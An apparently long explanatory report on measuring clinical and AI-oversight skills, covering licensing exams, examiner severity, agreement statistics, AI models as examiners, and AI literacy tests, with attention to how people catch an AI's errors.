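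The researchers compared complaint rates with scores on the parts of the clinical skills and written examinations, adjusting for sex, specialty, country of training and province. The last column gives the change in the rate of upheld complaints for a score two standard deviations lower.

| Part of the examination | Reliability | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Stations: communication | 0.41 | +38% |
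| Stations: history and physical examination | 0.66 | −2% (not significant) |
| Stations: problem solving | 0.54 | +2% (not significant) |
| Written: clinical decisions | 0.64 | +51% |
| Written: multiple choice | 0.91 | +25% |

Communication was the least reliable score in the table because examiners assessed it in only three or four of the 20 cases, but it was the only part of the clinical stations that predicted complaints. It also improved the prediction after the researchers accounted for the written decision score. The multiple-choice score was by far the most reliable, but it predicted complaints less well than either the communication or written decision score. Noise in the communication score probably made its relationship with complaints look weaker than it was. Tamblyn and colleagues recommend assessing communication in about 10 to 14 cases before making pass-or-fail decisions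 on it. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that many cases would raise its reliability to about 0.7.

Doctors' scores for examining patients at the other stations did not predict complaints, but their scores on a written test of decisions did. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that this is because the written "key feature" problems covered only the points in a case at which doctors tend to make mistakes that harm patients, whereas the stations also gave credit for routine steps that almost any doctor would get right. If that explanation is correct, a test's realism matters less than whether it asks people to make the decisions on which they differ.

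Complaints are also bound to reflect communication more than examination technique, because a patient knows when a doctor has been rude but may never learn that the doctor missed a heart murmur. The history and examination score did not predict complaints about the quality of care either, but there were only 203 of them. *Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care* (Wenghofer, Klass and colleagues, 2009) connects the Canadian scores with a more direct outcome.

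Even if scores are related to later complaints, an employer may learn little about one person from their score. The quarter of doctors with the lowest communication scores had 4.3 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.5 in the highest quarter, so most doctors in the lowest quarter would have none in a typical year. The complaint rate rose steadily as communication scores fell, without a sudden jump at any score, so these data do not indicate where to set a cut score.

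### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

The United States had a similar examination, Step 2 Clinical Skills, which became part of the licensing process in 2004. Candidates travelled to one of six cities and spent a day with standardised patients. The pandemic stopped it in March 2020, and the sponsors planned to bring back an improved version within 12 to 18 months. On 26 January 2021 they dropped that plan and discontinued the examination, as USMLE (2021) announced in *Work to relaunch USMLE Step 2 CS discontinued*.

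Critics of the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam objected mainly to its cost and to duplicated testing. Candidates had to pay for both the exam and the travel. *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a student board member of the American Academy of Family Physicians, who said students felt that their own schools already tested them adequately. Few candidates fail such exams, so many have to pay for each weak candidate identified. In the Canadian study, 6.7% failed at the first attempt, or about one in 15.

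In a podcast interview, *A Conversation about Discontinuing USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills* (USMLE, 2021), a representative of one of the sponsors said that the pandemic, cost and doubts about the examination's value all contributed to the decision to discontinue it, and that no single factor was decisive. While planning an online version, the sponsors had watched other testing organisations try to widen access to their examinations and concluded that internet connections, supervision and equal access could all cause problems. *Evolution of Clinical Skills Assessment in the USMLE* (2021) adds that medical training and practice were also changing.

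The case for keeping it was that schools have reasons to pass their own students, and that state boards need an independent result. The sponsors accepted much of this. They wrote in their announcement that independent assessments of clinical skills are important for licensing, and that the parts of other examinations covering similar ground are "not a replacement". One of those parts, a set of Step 1 questions on communication, measures knowledge of communication. In Miller's terms, the change moved communication from "shows how" down to "knows" or "knows how". The Canadian results suggest that this loses information, because scores for communication with patients correlated only 0.14 with overall written scores.

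The examination ended without anyone having shown that it measured the wrong thing, though its critics could reasonably say that nobody had shown it was worth the money. The argument that such an examination duplicates schools' own tests is much weaker for overseers of AI, since few have attended a school that tested them on the task. Cost may also be less of an obstacle. A radiologist who checks AI readings works at a screen, so her test needs no actors or travel to another city. Most of the expense is in preparing good cases, which many hospitals could share.

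### A station for an overseer

A hospital could build such a station around the CT tool by giving the radiologist twenty minutes, her usual workstation and a dozen scans with the tool's readings. Whether the result is valid depends on several features of the design.

The AI output has to look as it does at work, with the same highlighting and probability scores. The planted errors should be ones the tool really makes, with the scores it really gives them, because a false bleed marked 51% is much easier to doubt than one marked 97%. If the explanation for the Canadian results is right, the tester should also concentrate on errors that some radiologists miss and that would harm a patient, since an error that everybody catches takes up testing time without showing any difference between radiologists.

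An examination must mix right and wrong AI advice, so that candidates cannot score well by rejecting everything. The proportion is hard to choose, as the mammography experiments show. If the examination has several stations, it would help for the AI to be right throughout at one or two of them. If every station contains exactly one planted error, candidates will soon notice the pattern and, once they have found the error, accept the rest of the advice without checking it.

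The time allowed per case should match the job. A radiologist with ten minutes per scan can ignore the tool and read every scan herself, which tests her skill as a radiologist more than her oversight. With thirty seconds, she has little choice but to trust the tool. The tester needs to find out how long people actually spend on a case, which may be less than the official schedule allows.

The candidate also needs realistic ways to override the AI. A screen that offers only "agree" and "disagree" leaves out much of what a good overseer does, such as rewriting the report, setting the tool aside for an unsuitable patient or calling a colleague. These options should take about as much effort as they do at work. If an override normally requires a written justification, a test with a one-click override will make people look more independent than they are.

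Finally, the tester must know the right answer, for instance from a later scan or from a panel of experts who have not seen the AI's reading. Some scenarios that work well for teaching do not meet this requirement. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) proposes simulations in which an AI recommendation contradicts the learner's own judgement. In one example, a student wants to send a woman with chest pain home, but the AI recommends admitting her. Heslin points out that such a disagreement does not show that either side is wrong. This suits teaching, because the discussion is about reasoning, but a tester could not score the student's decision as a hit or a false alarm without first establishing which of the two was right.

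### A live AI assistant in simulated consultations

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) came close to building such stations in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, although their aim was to test an AI assistant. One of the three works for the assistant's maker. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 consultations by voice with a simulated patient, a language model working from a script. The cases came from a pool of 40 that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The researchers randomized whether the assistant was visible in each consultation. When it was, it listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask, which the doctor could use or ignore. Afterwards the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other doctors judged them without knowing whether the assistant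 had been visible.

The doctors' lists included the right diagnosis in 75% of the 140 consultations with the assistant and 65% of the 120 without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 22.6.

To measure overreliance, the researchers ran the assistant in the background even when the doctor could not see it. In consultations where its main suggestion was wrong, they counted how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched that suggestion. This happened in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the assistant was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden, so doctors who saw the assistant would probably have made a large share of these mistakes anyway. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but its confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study does not establish that the assistant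 caused any overreliance.

According to the published counts, when the assistant's main suggestion was right, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in about 82% of consultations if the doctor could see it and 64% if it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and 16 or 17 when it was wrong. If these rough figures hold up, the doctors moved toward the assistant's opinion almost regardless of whether it was right.

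These results don't show which of the 13 doctors are good overseers. Each doctor saw about four wrong suggestions on average, and one who followed two of the four would have a rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 85%. The doctors also got different cases by chance and had between 7 and 15 consultations with the assistant. At the assistant's natural error rate, each doctor would need about 55 assisted consultations, or five and a half hours, to see 20 wrong suggestions. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and a better model would make fewer mistakes, so each doctor would need even more consultations. Testing individuals would therefore require planting errors and giving everyone the same ones.

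The doctors also worked from home in a quiet room without interruptions, which is easier than working in a clinic. However, they could not look anything up, which at work is one of the main ways to check a doubtful suggestion. A simulated patient would suit examiners because it needs no actor and is available at any hour, but a later check found that this one had departed from its role in 16 of the 260 consultations. Excluding those consultations barely changed the average, but in an exam, a candidate who failed because the patient gave a misleading answer would have good grounds for appeal.

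### AI stations for dental students

*Preparing the AI-Ready Dentist* (Osathanon, Vacharaksa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of OSCE station for dental students, both at Miller's "shows how" level. In one, a screen shows photographs of a patient's mouth and an AI's list of possible diagnoses, including a harmless-looking white patch and an early cancer. The student appraises the list, uses it to reach a diagnosis and explains the decision. In the other, an AI tool estimates an adult patient's risk of tooth decay, and the student interprets the estimate, explains it to a simulated patient and agrees on a plan with them.

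The second station tests whether a person can explain to a patient what an AI has concluded and how far to trust it, which the Madrid study did not test. The Canadian results are a reason to take that skill seriously. But the proposal only sketches what to assess and includes no results from students. It does not specify whether the AI's list is ever wrong, so a student who simply repeated the top diagnosis might pass. A dental school would have to write two versions of each station, one in which the AI is right and one in which it is wrong, and decide which students see which. It would also have to settle what counts as a safe decision when the photograph alone cannot rule out cancer. And it would need many more stations, because with the illustrative single-station reliability of 0.15, a total score from two stations has a reliability of 0.26.

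## The PACES examination: how far a score depends on who marks it

Doctors who want to become members of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians must pass a clinical examination called PACES (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills). Two examiners watch each candidate at every station and mark independently. Both see the same patient and hear the same words, so if one regularly gives lower marks than the other, the difference must come from the examiners.

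*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) used these pairs to estimate how severe each examiner was. Medical educators call severe examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. The data were 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004. Each candidate met ten examiners and received 14 marks, each from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass). The pass mark was 41 out of 56.

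### Separating severity from ability

An examiner's average mark is a poor measure of severity, because she may have seen weak candidates or worked at a difficult station. The many-facet Rasch model estimates all of these influences together:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *C* − *T* − *M* − *E*

*P* is the probability that a candidate gets a particular mark rather than the one below it. *C* is the candidate's ability, *T* the difficulty of the station, *M* the difficulty of earning that mark and *E* the examiner's severity. Both sides are measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. A candidate who has an even chance of a pass rather than a fail from an average examiner has a 42% chance from an examiner one standard deviation more severe and a 58% chance from one who is one standard deviation more lenient.

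The method resembles the ranking of chess players. If Dr Adams examines with Dr Brown, and Brown later examines with Dr Clark, the model can compare Adams with Clark even though they have never examined together. This requires a chain of shared sessions that connects all the examiners. When McManus and colleagues analysed only two consecutive sittings, the examiners fell into 19 unconnected groups, so an organisation with a few examiners in scattered hospitals could not count on using the method.

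| Source of difference | Standard deviation (logits) | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.87 | 87% |
| Examiners | 0.33 | 12% |
| Stations | 0.10 | 1% |

The percentages leave out random noise and interactions, such as an examiner who is harder on one kind of candidate, or a candidate who is better at examining hearts than lungs. The 87% is therefore not the reliability of the examination, which McManus and colleagues put at 0.82. They warn that even this figure may be too high, for the same reason.

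Correcting the marks for severity and station difficulty would have changed about 4% of the results. Of the 10,145 candidates, 263 (2.6%) failed but would have passed on corrected marks, and 156 (1.5%) passed but would have failed. The effect is small mainly because every candidate meets ten examiners, which limits the influence of any one severe or lenient examiner, as *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* points out. If examiners are assigned at random, the average severity that a candidate faces has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 logits. The ordinary standard error of a score near the pass mark is about three times as large, equivalent to three marks, so a candidate who scores exactly 41 could have a true score anywhere from 35 to 47.

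Scores in other examinations have depended much more on who marked them. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a 2008 OSCE of communication skills in which differences in examiner severity accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, and differences in student ability for 10.3%.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

A hospital that tests its own overseers would more likely have two examiners mark the same people and calculate the percentage of cases in which they agree. That percentage is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary eye specialists each examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs,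 or 88%. But one approved 58 dogs and the other 53, and two people approving dogs at random at those rates would agree about 86% of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, *p*꜀:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*꜀) / (1 − *p*꜀)

This measure of agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the dogs it was 0.18. The two specialists rejected eight dogs between them but agreed on only one of those rejections. If nearly all candidates are competent, two examiners of overseers could likewise agree on almost every pass but disagree about who is unsafe.

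Kappa has a weakness too, because its value depends on the mix of cases. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that approvals and rejections were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values across studies. It is better to publish the full table of verdicts, or at least the agreement on each verdict, which in the original data was 94% for approving a dog and 22% for rejecting one.

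For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its "absolute agreement" form, it is the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences between candidates. If one examiner gives three candidates 50, 60 and 70 points and another gives them 40, 50 and 60, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.67 because the second examiner is always ten points lower. The ICC also falls when the candidates are more similar, even if the examiners' marks are no further apart.

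### More stations or more examiners

Kappa and the ICC measure how well examiners agree about the same performance, but not how much a person's score would change at another station. Earlier sections showed that this variation between stations is a large source of error. Generalizability theory covers both. Robert Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) shows how to split the variance in scores into components and then predict the reliability of a test with any number of tasks and examiners.

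In many OSCEs each station has its own examiners, a design that statisticians describe as examiners "nested" in stations. With *n*ₛ stations and *n*ₑ examiners at each, the generalizability coefficient, which is the theory's version of reliability, is

*G* = *V*(person) / [*V*(person) + *V*(person × station) / *n*ₛ + *V*(residual) / (*n*ₛ × *n*ₑ)]

*V*(person) is the variance from lasting differences between people. *V*(person × station) arises because different people do well at different stations. The residual contains an examiner's particular opinion of a particular performance, plus any remaining noise. Suppose the three components are 1, 4 and 2.

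| Design | Calculation | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 stations, 1 examiner each | 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.2) | 0.63 |
| 10 stations, 2 examiners each | 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.1) | 0.67 |
| 10 stations, unlimited examiners | 1 / (1 + 0.4) | 0.71 |
| 20 stations, 1 examiner each | 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1) | 0.77 |

Ten stations with two examiners each and twenty stations with one each both require twenty sets of marks, but the twenty stations give a clearly more reliable score. A second examiner reduces only the residual error, whereas a new station also reduces the error from the choice of cases. Even with unlimited examiners, ten stations would be less reliable than twenty with one examiner each. The invented numbers assume more reliable scores than some real exams produce. In *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, lasting differences between 278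 students made up 4.8% of the variance in station scores, and the combined student-by-station and residual component made up 51%.

The table also assumes that a candidate meets new examiners at each station. If the same two people mark everything, their opinion of the candidate affects her score at every station. In Brennan's essay example, the same two raters mark all of a person's work. Doubling the number of essays from three to six raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.82, less than the 0.85 predicted by the Spearman-Brown formula, which doesn't distinguish between sources of error.

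McManus and colleagues accept the arithmetic but object to using single examiners, because people may mark more carefully when a colleague is marking the same performance and because nobody can detect the hawks with only one examiner per station. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls the statistical side of this "the problem of one". In the example above, a tester with one examiner per station would see a single component of 6 and could not tell that 4 of it came from the stations and 2 from the residual.

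A test of AI oversight can mostly avoid this dilemma. The overseer works at a screen, so the tester can record the session. The test can then use many stations with one examiner at each, and a second examiner can mark a random sample of the recordings later.

### Severity and the pass mark

The coefficient *G* measures how reliably an exam ranks candidates. Examiner severity distorts the ranking only when candidates meet different examiners, because a hawk who marks everyone lowers all the marks equally. With a fixed pass mark, however, a hawk fails people whom a dove would have passed, even if everyone meets the same examiners. For pass/fail decisions, Brennan therefore recommends the index of dependability, which also counts the variance in station difficulty and examiner severity as error. In the invented example, if severity has a variance of 1 and all stations are equally hard, ten stations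 with one examiner each have a dependability of 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.59.

*Agreement between simulated patients and faculty* shows how much the choice of examiner can change a score. Three kinds of examiner marked the communication skills of the same 32 trainees at six stations. The three groups' scores were about equally reliable, at 0.75 to 0.78, but the average score was 49 from specialists in the trainees' own field, 54 from other faculty and 65 from the simulated patients. With a pass mark of 57, the average trainee would fail if marked by the specialists but pass if marked by the simulated patients.

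To pass PACES today, a candidate must score at least 126 in total and reach a minimum in each of seven skills, according to MRCP(UK)'s *Pass marks explained*. A test of overseers could also combine a total pass mark with a minimum for each skill. Boyd, the radiologist who caught 80% of the CT tool's errors but overturned 40% of its correct readings, might pass on a combined score but would fail a separate minimum for leaving correct readings alone. However, each skill score is based on fewer marks than the total, so it is noisier, and a single severe examiner affects it more.

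### What examiner training achieves

New PACES examiners have one day of training, during which they mark at least two rounds of five candidates without their marks counting. The examiners' guide from MRCP(UK) (2025), the body that runs the examination, also requires each pair to spend at least 30 to 40 minutes before the first candidate agreeing on the patient's signs and on what a satisfactory performance would be. The colleges already trained and monitored examiners in the years McManus and colleagues studied, but differences in examiners' severity still accounted for 12% of the systematic variance. More experienced examiners were, if anything, slightly more severe.

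Telling examiners how their marking compares with others' seems to reduce differences in severity. Among 51 OSCE examiners who marked both before and after such feedback, the variance due to severity fell by about 36%, although the comparison was not randomised. Detailed marking instructions may also help. In a set of admissions interviews, examiners differed little in severity, which *Past-behavioural versus situational questions in a postgraduate admissions multiple mini-interview* attributes to standardised questions and to rating scales that describe each score.

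McManus and colleagues nevertheless advise against telling hawks and doves to change, because statistics can correct a constant bias but not one that keeps shifting. Severity seemed fairly stable, with estimates from two separate periods correlating at 0.60 for examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates. They prefer to pair a hawk with a dove, which makes the raw marks usable without correction.

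That advice suits an examination with a thousand examiners and years of data. Even after an examiner has marked 50 candidates, the estimate of their severity has a standard error of 0.19 logits, more than half the spread between examiners. A hospital that tests a dozen radiologists a year will never be able to tell reliably which of its examiners are hawks, so it would do better to rely on training, feedback and a precise marking sheet.

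### Which parts of an overseer's test need a judge

Much of an overseer's test can be scored without an examiner, so an examiner's severity and halo effects cannot affect those scores. If the tester planted the errors, a computer can compare each decision with the answer key and count hits and false alarms. It can also check whether the radiologist marked the bleed in the right place and sent a report to the safety officer, and measure how long she took to halt a faulty system.

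Examiners are needed to judge the quality of her explanation to a colleague, whether the report to the safety officer was clear enough to act on, and overrides where the right answer is uncertain. These judgements are open to the halo effect, which *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* describes as one of the most studied examiner effects. An examiner who has just heard a confident, well-organised explanation may give the decision behind it too much credit. Having one examiner mark the explanation and another mark the written record of the decision would limit this.

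Hindsight is probably a bigger danger in testing oversight than in testing bedside skills, because the examiner usually knows whether the AI was wrong. Suppose the CT tool reports "no bleed" on a blurred scan, and the radiologist asks for a second scan before accepting the result. The same decision, made on the same information, looks like excellent judgement to an examiner who knows that the tool missed a bleed, but like a wasted scan and an unnecessary dose of radiation to one who knows that the tool was right.

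For PACES, MRCP(UK) recommends that examiners first examine the patient themselves, ideally without reading the clinical information, so that they see the case as the candidate will and expect candidates to find only what an examiner can find. Examiners of overseers could do the same by working through each case with the AI's output, writing down what they would do, and marking the candidate's reasoning before learning the answer. Researchers commonly blind markers, and a Pakistani trial of doctors advised by a language model used three blinded markers.

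Even blinded examiners may disagree about whether an override was justified. One may think that any blurred scan deserves a second look, while another thinks that a department could not keep up with its work if it repeated every blurred scan. More training will not settle this, because they disagree about policy. The hospital has to choose a policy before the test and tell the candidates. For the remaining disputes, the tester could show each case to a panel in advance. If six of ten radiologists would order the second scan and four would not, either decision should earn credit. Dropping all such cases would make the marks more consistent but leave out the situations in which an overseer most needs judgement.

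### AI models as examiners

Examiners are expensive, and several research groups have tried to replace some of them with AI. *Can artificial intelligence outperform experts in assessing clinical skills?* (Wang and Wang, 2026) compared AI systems with pairs of experts at two student competitions in China. The AI systems and the experts scored each skill from 0 to 100 using the same criteria.

| Skill | Average score, experts | Average score, AI | Correlation | ICC |
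|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a breathing tube | 66.9 | 68.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Taking a history | 74.0 | 65.8 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) | 88.2 | 84.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The AI marked history taking about eight points lower than the experts did. Without that difference, the ICC would have been roughly 0.54. The published averages, spreads and correlations imply that the AI and the experts typically differed by about nine points on the breathing tube and seven on CPR. The AI was therefore slightly closer to the experts on CPR, even though the ICC for CPR was very poor. The students' CPR scores were so similar that a seven-point difference was enough to change their ranking. The samples were also small, with at most 24 students per skill, and Wang and Wang excluded three students whose two scores differed by more than 30 points, which are cases an examination board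 would want to know about.

The AI systems gave identical scores when they marked the same performances again the next day, so their repeatability was 1.0, even for CPR. Two human experts agreed with each other almost as well, at 0.97 to 0.99. Despite this consistency, the AI systems' scores still differed from the experts' scores.

In Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues' *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (2025), ChatGPT-4 marked the interviews of 11 Japanese medical students more leniently than physicians did. The median total was 30 out of 36 from the model and 24 from the physicians, and the ICC for the total was zero. The physicians watched videos while the model had only transcripts and the students' notes, so the comparison was unequal. The model still gave marks for physical examination, which it could not observe. Yokose and colleagues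 used the model in January 2024, and newer ones can process video, but a tester should still check that an AI examiner declines to mark what it cannot observe.

AI does better at checking text against a precise list. Kubota, Nishimura and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education*, cite a study of notes by 168 students in which an early version of ChatGPT made errors in 1% of marking decisions, compared with 7.2% for the simulated patients who normally did the marking. They propose that AI should find the relevant moments in a recording and suggest marks, and that a human examiner should accept, change or reject each one and decide the final score. The risks they list include automated marking overvaluing whatever is easy to detect, examiners losing their skill, and an unnoticed model update changing the standard from one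 year to the next.

### Using an AI to certify people who oversee AI

An examiner who checks an AI's suggested marks is herself overseeing an AI, so she is subject to automation bias too. If she accepts 98% of the suggestions, the AI may be excellent or she may have stopped checking. To find out which, the examination board would have to plant some wrong suggestions and compare her marks with those she gives unaided.

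An AI examiner used to certify overseers may also make the same mistakes as the AI they oversee. Suppose the examiner and the CT tool both mistake a calcium deposit for blood. A radiologist who correctly rejects the tool's reading is then marked as raising a false alarm, while a colleague who accepts it gets credit. Over many such cases, the test would favour people who agree with the AI where it is wrong. Using another company's model as the examiner would help only to the extent that its errors are different, which the tester would have to establish.

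In PACES, a biased human examiner is only one of ten, so the other examiners' marks dilute the bias and reveal it. If one AI marked every candidate at every station, its errors would repeat in every score. The reliability figures would still look excellent, and there would be no second examiner to compare the AI with.

The answer key should therefore not depend on any AI. If the key is fixed in advance, an AI can safely do much of the clerical work, such as transcribing what the overseer said or finding when she opened the original scan. If it also suggests marks, people should mark a random sample of the recordings before seeing its suggestions. The board should also keep a set of old recordings and have the AI mark them again after every update. Otherwise, if an update made the AI more lenient, that year's candidates would seem better than they were.

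## US Navy robotics trainees: what tests of AI knowledge miss

A computer can mark a multiple-choice quiz in a second, without an examiner. If quiz scores showed who oversees AI well, tests with planted errors or simulated patients would be unnecessary. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) compared several quizzes with practical work among people training as robotics specialists for the US Navy, who will use AI systems but not build them.

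### The course and the tests

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University ran a six-week course for 13 trainees in mid-2024 and another 13 in early 2025. Most of it was hands-on robotics. Six modules dealt with AI, including data quality, bias and how to tell that a system is failing. In each module, the trainees took the same short quiz before and after working on a project with a simulated AI system.

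Before and after the course, the trainees also took a general test of AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a non-expert needs to use AI sensibly. The first group got 30 questions that Marie Hornberger and two colleagues had written for university students. In one, trainees had to pick which of four research fields is also a subfield of AI. The answer is natural language processing, and the wrong options include blockchain and bioinformatics. Bogart and colleagues decided that a robot operator has little use for such knowledge. For the second group, they dropped 17 questions as esoteric, outdated or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones. In one question on the revised test, trainees had to pick the false statement about generative AI, and the statement marked as false is that it has a deep understanding of the content it generates. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and an overseer's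 view on this seems unlikely to affect her work.

The second group finished with a competition against five military intelligence specialists who had not taken the course. Four of its tasks involved AI:

- **Scenario questions.** These were multiple-choice questions in naval settings. In one, the trainee is checking a model that predicts landing-gear failures against engineers' reports, and finds that many reports say only "mechanical issue" or "general maintenance". The right answer is that the model may struggle to learn, because the labels in its training data are inconsistent.
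- **Dataset.** Competitors took smartphone photographs of what a ground robot on the lookout for intruders would see, then organised and described them as training data.
- **Explanations.** They answered open-ended questions about their reasoning and the difficulties they had met in collecting the images.
- **Robot.** They collected images on three-minute robot runs, labelled them and trained a model to recognise objects such as footballs. Their score was the model's best F1, a figure that combines the share of real objects the model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

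### Before and after the course

The trainees' scores on the module quizzes rose clearly. In the second group, the *p*-value was 0.0002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a rise. Their scores on the general tests did not rise significantly (*p* = 0.165 for the first version and 0.28 for the revised one).

Both results have possible explanations other than the general tests missing what the trainees had learned. The module quizzes were identical before and after, so part of the gain may come from remembering the questions. With 13 people, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about 0.85 standard deviations of the individual changes. That would be a large gain on a general test after a few days of teaching. The first group's result may be weaker still because, according to the paper's text, a scheduling mistake meant that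 only three of the 13 took the final test, although a table lists 12.

After the course, the trainees did significantly worse on questions about handling data, even though they had practised this. Bogart and colleagues point out that the course taught the skills without emphasising the terminology, so the questions may have measured vocabulary. Trainees also did worse on a question about the main problem with "black box" AI, whose reasoning people cannot inspect. The most common answer marked wrong was that people may trust its decisions without question, which is arguably the most important thing an overseer can know about such systems. The researchers found this answer plausible and dropped the question.

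### Which test predicted the practical work

Bogart and colleagues conclude from correlations in the second group that the scenario questions measured applied AI literacy better than the general tests did. They propose these questions as a new kind of test.

| | Revised general test | Module quizzes | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario questions | 0.74 | 0.80 | – |
| Explanations | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
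| Dataset | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Robot | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Only ten people had all six scores. With so few people, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.9. The paper describes the correlation as significant, but its *p*-value is about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The claim that one test is better than the other also depends on the gap between their correlations. For the robot task, a standard significance test for comparing two correlations in the same people gives a *p*-value of about 0.4 for the gap between 0.61 and 0.43, so the gap could easily be chance. For the dataset task, the general test was the better predictor. The gap is hard to attribute to chance only for the explanations (0.70 against 0.24, *p* about 0.02). This is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion, but the paper's text says that the general test predicted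 the explanations better, while its table shows the opposite. The writers may have confused the explanations with the dataset task, where the table does put the general test ahead.

The researchers also proposed the scenario questions as a test only after seeing that the correlations looked good. They had originally written them as a competition task. Unlike the original general test, the questions followed the themes of the course, so their advantage may partly reflect a closer match with what the trainees had just studied. Another group of trainees would have to take both tests before anyone could rely on the difference.

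If the correlations are exactly right, about 64% of trainees in the top half on the general test would also be in the top half on the robot task. For the scenario questions, the figure would be about 71%. Either test would be better than chance, but an employer who relied on one of them would still misjudge many people.

The scenario questions are also a quiz, which is perhaps why they correlate so strongly with the other two. On Miller's pyramid, they test whether a person "knows how". The landing-gear question describes the vague reports and offers the correct diagnosis as one of four options, whereas a working engineer would have to notice the vagueness herself. The practical tasks also involved little oversight. Taking good training photographs is useful work with AI, but nobody in the competition had to catch an AI's wrong outputs among its correct ones and decide what to do about them.

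Bogart and colleagues do not know whether their questions worked because of the naval setting or the kind of thinking they required. The general tests mostly called for remembering and understanding, while the scenarios called for applying, analysing and evaluating. If the kind of thinking matters, hospitals and navies could save money by sharing one set of scenarios, but if the setting matters, each job needs its own.

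### Larger tests of AI knowledge

Other researchers have built knowledge tests with far more people. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, cut 282 questions from existing tests and online courses down to a 51-question test called AICOS. A 12-question short form followed in 2026. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, wrote a test specifically about generative AI. They call it "performance-based" because its answers are right or wrong rather than matters of opinion, but all 20 questions are multiple choice.

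| Test | Questions | Sample | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICOS | 51 | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.83 |
| AICOS short form | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.71 |
| GLAT | 20 | 355 students in higher education | 0.80 |

Internal consistency estimates a test's reliability from how well people's answers to different questions agree. These figures are good for such short tests, but they do not measure whether the questions are the right ones for an overseer. In one short-form question, printed in *Items in the AICOS Long Version*, people pick which of four applications does not use AI. The correct answer is a website chatbot that responds to predefined questions. Other questions concern streaming recommendations and the risks of predictive policing. None of the 12 requires a person to judge whether a particular output is wrong.

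Most of the validity evidence for AICOS comes from comparing it with other quizzes. Its scores correlated at 0.58 with a selection of questions from two earlier tests. People with a background in computer science did better than others. To assess "predictive validity", Markus and colleagues compared AICOS scores with scores on a five-question technical knowledge quiz taken in the same session, and found a correlation of 0.42. They acknowledge that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour, and suggest adding practical tasks.

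### Self-ratings

Asking people to rate themselves is even cheaper. On the *MAILS* questionnaire (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024), respondents rate, from 0 to 10, statements such as "I can assess what advantages and disadvantages the use of an artificial intelligence entails."

Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took a knowledge test. The average correlation between the two was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. If the true correlation is close to this, an employer could infer almost nothing about a person's test score from their self-rating. Measurement noise does not explain the weak correlation. In the main AICOS study, correcting for the imperfect reliability of both measures raises the correlation only from 0.04 to 0.05.

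The evidence is narrow, though. All three studies come from one research programme, recruited German speakers and used versions of the same questionnaire. The study of the AICOS short form accounts for 77% of the weight in the pooled result, and its published figures are inconsistent. It reports a correlation of 0.05 with a *p*-value of 0.11, but with 2,131 people the *p*-value should be about 0.02. Without that study, the pooled correlation is 0.107 and the confidence interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which rules out very little.

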